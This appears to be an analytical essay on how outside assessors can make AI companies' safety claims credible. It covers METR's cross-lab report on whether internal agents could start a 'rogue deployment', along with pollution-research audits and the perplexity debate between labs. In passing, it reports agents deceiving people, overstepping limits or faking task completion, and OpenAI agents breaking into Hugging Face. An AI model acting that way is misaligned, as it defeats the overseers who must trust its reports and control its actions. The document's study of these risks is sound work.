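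| Company | Conduct that fits its leaders' warnings | Conduct that fits them badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began working with embedded evaluators by November | Weakened its pause pledge; went ahead with its share offering |
| OpenAI | Paused model training after the Hugging Face attack; delayed its share offering | Weakened its pause pledge; executives reportedly brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attack |
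| Google DeepMind | Added misalignment and internal use of models to its safety framework | Weakened its pause pledge |
| xAI | Signed the White House accord | Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team |

Musk's support for Amodei looks especially unconvincing given xAI's record. The other three labs' weakened pledges have two plausible explanations. A lab that never meant to pause would drop its promise once it became hard to keep. But a worried lab might also drop it, because pausing alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The July signatories described this second problem, and their request for shared tools makes sense as a response.

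One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether labs take steps that wouldn't put them behind their rivals. A lab that wants a coordinated pause can say in advance what should trigger it, what should end it and who should decide. The Future of Life Institute found that the calls for a pause up to June left all three undefined. Each call also depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under rules that others could verify. Amodei's November outline is a step towards concrete rules, and Anthropic began working with evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The White House accord, which all the main American labs signed, contains no trigger for a pause.

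## Are findings more credible when an outsider assembles them?

Rival labs can give an outsider evidence that they would never show one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, relied on such evidence to study Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. The report examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission.

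### How METR produced the report

Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

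METR assessed the companies, whereas a system card assesses one model, usually when it goes on sale. If a company's staff use a model before then, an agent could cause trouble inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are a much better way to study this kind of risk.

METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to go rogue. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

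METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Two months after the report came out, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits that forecast, but we can't use it to judge whether METR was right about February and March.

### What four separate bylines could not have done

METR found that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it in its chain of thought, which made monitoring more likely to work. The finding depended on how the models were designed, which the companies keep hidden. To sign it in a joint paper, researchers at each lab would have needed to know how their rivals had built their best models, or to take their rivals' word for it. METR needed only four confidential answers. Because the labs didn't have to exchange plans, this also carried less antitrust risk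 than a direct exchange would have.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to keep the answers apart, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR also collected private reports of misbehaviour from companies and combined them with incidents from system cards and its own tests. Pooling made these admissions less risky for each company, especially since METR let companies remain anonymous.

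An outsider can also be blunt about weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

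METR still had to take some things on trust, such as the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Its findings also became dated quickly, because by September GPT-6 Astra relied less on written reasoning.

### What the companies still controlled

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, to correct facts or add information. METR described the companies' remaining influence in a frank footnote.

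Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice, even after reading a damning private report. Readers therefore can't tell from the four companies named on the published report how many took part at the start.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies removed was important to the report's conclusions. Readers learn more from this than from an ordinary omission because METR had seen the missing material. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company removed something important, and METR would flag 80% of such cases. If METR flags nothing, the chance falls to about 5%, or to about 11% if METR would flag only half of such cases.

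However, METR decided for itself what counted as important, and admitted that it set a fairly high bar for resisting redactions. Some interesting details were redacted without a note. The statement also can't cover evidence that a company never showed METR.

METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of limited use for judging which lab is safest. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, ranks companies openly. In its summer 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the French company Mistral came last. The institute can risk offending them because its grades don't depend on access to their internal models.

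### Who pays METR

METR is funded by donations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It received $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, and doesn't accept payment from labs for evaluations, according to Longterm Wiki. But labs give it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

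The point about authority is more serious. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and its decisions along the way. The report still has value. METR volunteered most of the facts that critics use against it, and an evaluator wholly controlled by the companies would be unlikely to conclude that their agents could plausibly go rogue. But METR also found that the danger was still limited, which made the conclusion one the companies could accept, so it tested METR's independence less than a harsher finding would have.

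METR said it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a second report by early December.

### Car makers and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit, has worked for two sides with opposing interests since 1980. It studies the health effects of vehicle emissions and other pollution. Half of its core funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry (Heierbacher 2010, *Health Effects Institute (United States)*). The EPA wrote in its 2020 funding plan that this partnership had lasted since the institute was founded.

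American car makers had settled the smog case only 11 years before the institute opened, so there was good reason to doubt research they paid for. Yet GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's audit office, found that officials at both the EPA and the car companies considered the institute's work credible and objective. At the time, 24 manufacturers were contributing, and the institute had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. The EPA and the car companies had both paid for the work their officials were judging, but they would have wanted different results.

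The institute's hardest test began with a Harvard study of more than 8,000 people in six American cities. Over 14 to 16 years, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*. In 1997 the EPA used this study and an American Cancer Society study of 552,138 people to justify its first limits on fine particles. The EPA, industry and campaign groups all wanted an independent check.

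The institute appointed a team under the statistician Daniel Krewski. The project covered both studies (Health Effects Institute, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, 2000). The team first compared a sample of the original records with the data the researchers had analysed, and recalculated the published results. It then tried other statistical models to see whether the findings depended on the original researchers' choices.

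In the Six Cities sample, the auditors found two wrong dates of death among 250 and two wrong causes of death. Mistakes were more common in the answers about exposure to dust and fumes at work, with 14 and 15 errors among 249 questionnaires. Krewski's team still reproduced the main results. The car industry had helped pay for this check, which could have undermined an expensive regulation but instead supported the science behind it.

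The institute probably benefited from answering to two sides with opposite biases, as Krishna and Morgan's model would predict. METR is in a loosely similar position, since its donors presumably worry about AI risk, while the companies that supply its evidence would generally prefer reassuring results.

After the reanalysis, critics still attacked the original research as "secret science" because outsiders could not inspect the data, and Scott Pruitt revived the complaint when he ran the EPA. In 2017 another group of Harvard researchers used Medicare records, the largest and most public source of data on Americans' health, and also found that fine particles raised death rates, even at levels below the legal limit, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. Krewski's audit had made it unlikely that the first result came from careless or dishonest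 handling of the data, and the Medicare study showed the same pattern in different people.

### Companies as reviewers

An outsider can also reduce companies' control by limiting them to commenting. For the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) brought together published evidence with help from more than 100 experts. Governments had commissioned the series at a 2023 summit in Britain. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

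The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists industry in its acknowledgements as a group of reviewers, alongside civil society. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the project, had ultimate responsibility for the text. A company could object to a sentence but couldn't veto it or take its name off the report in protest. Governments also had less power than they do over an IPCC summary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) specified in an update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report*, that the advisory panel had given only technical feedback.

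This structure largely avoids reducing the findings to what every party will accept, though reviewers can still influence a text in ways that readers don't see. The authors were also limited to synthesising evidence, without the kind of access to internal models that METR had. They made no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes, so companies had less to dispute.

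The report is also not entirely separate from the labs' joint papers, because Bengio co-authored the intelligence-explosion paper seven months after the report. A reader who finds the same warning in both should not count Bengio's judgement twice.

### Arguing in public about perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way of informing readers, by disagreeing under their own names. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that labs agree on common limits to AI progress, based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone.

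Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave the next two tokens in the text probabilities of 50% and 12.5%. The geometric mean of those figures is 25%, and perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss.

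Labs measure this loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant, so the measurement doesn't capture what it learns then.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

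The figures showed a change in OpenAI's pace that outsiders hadn't been able to measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed them for METR with Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI a year earlier. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one.

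Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. That makes the disclosure a better signal of sincerity than a signature on a joint statement, although it also let OpenAI advertise its progress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea of shared limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that neither said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

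### Anthropic's reply

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI's contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

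First, a limit on loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

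Kaplan also argued that labs could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. He added that if labs faced a limit only on pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated environments for this training, and he disclosed evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. This disclosure deserves more trust than his general criticism of a rival's plan because it is an admission about Anthropic's own methods.

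The two labs disagreed less than their exchange might suggest. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among four weaknesses of the proposal. They think limiting perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Kaplan suggested that labs also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of development work.

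A more basic difficulty is that perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two words. One always prefers the right word but gives it only a 60% chance, so its perplexity is about 1.67. The other prefers the right word nine times in ten and always gives its preferred word a 95% chance. Its perplexity is about 1.41, which looks better even though it makes more mistakes.

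Readers still can't say which lab is ahead on this measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. They can't check either curve, but they did get two sets of private data and a specific list of objections. If the labs had negotiated a joint text, they might have agreed only that progress should be measured in several ways, and left out the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3.

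### Designing better assessments

An assessor should name every company that begins an assessment, including any that later leaves. METR let companies leave without public notice, which probably made them more willing to try something new but also made participation hard to interpret. If public exits would scare companies away, an assessor could at least publish how many started.

Companies also need to be able to correct mistakes and protect real secrets without having the power to approve the conclusions. METR and the *International AI Safety Report* both managed this, whereas an IPCC summary lost some of its most sensitive figures during government approval. METR could also publish how many passages each company removed and what kind of information those passages contained. That would reveal little to competitors and make METR's redaction statement easier to judge.

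Assessors should be able to pick original records at random. Krewski's team did this with questionnaires and death records, and the FDA obtained results for individual rats in the kidney project. An AI assessor could do the same with monitoring logs and rely less on a company's summary. If 2% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 250 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time.

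The Health Effects Institute is a good argument for stable funding from parties that want different answers. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)* records a $25 million EPA grant for that period. This one funder therefore gave about $5 million a year, more than the Frontier Model Forum's total revenue in 2025. A government and several labs could fund AI assessments similarly, preferably for years at a time so that neither side could cut off the money after an unfavorable report.

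Money wouldn't secure access, however, because METR's next report depends on the companies agreeing to take part again. Amodei's proposed legislation would give embedded evaluators a legal right of access, which would address Gyges's objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The law would also need to specify who chooses the evaluators, since a lab could otherwise pick the ones it found easiest to work with.

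The perplexity exchange supports sharing measurements but keeping commentary separate. An outsider could test every lab's pretrained models on the same secret text and score them per character, because labs split text into tokens differently. Each lab could then publish its own interpretation beside the results. Kaplan could still object that the scores don't reflect reinforcement learning, and readers could check that objection against figures that neither company had produced.
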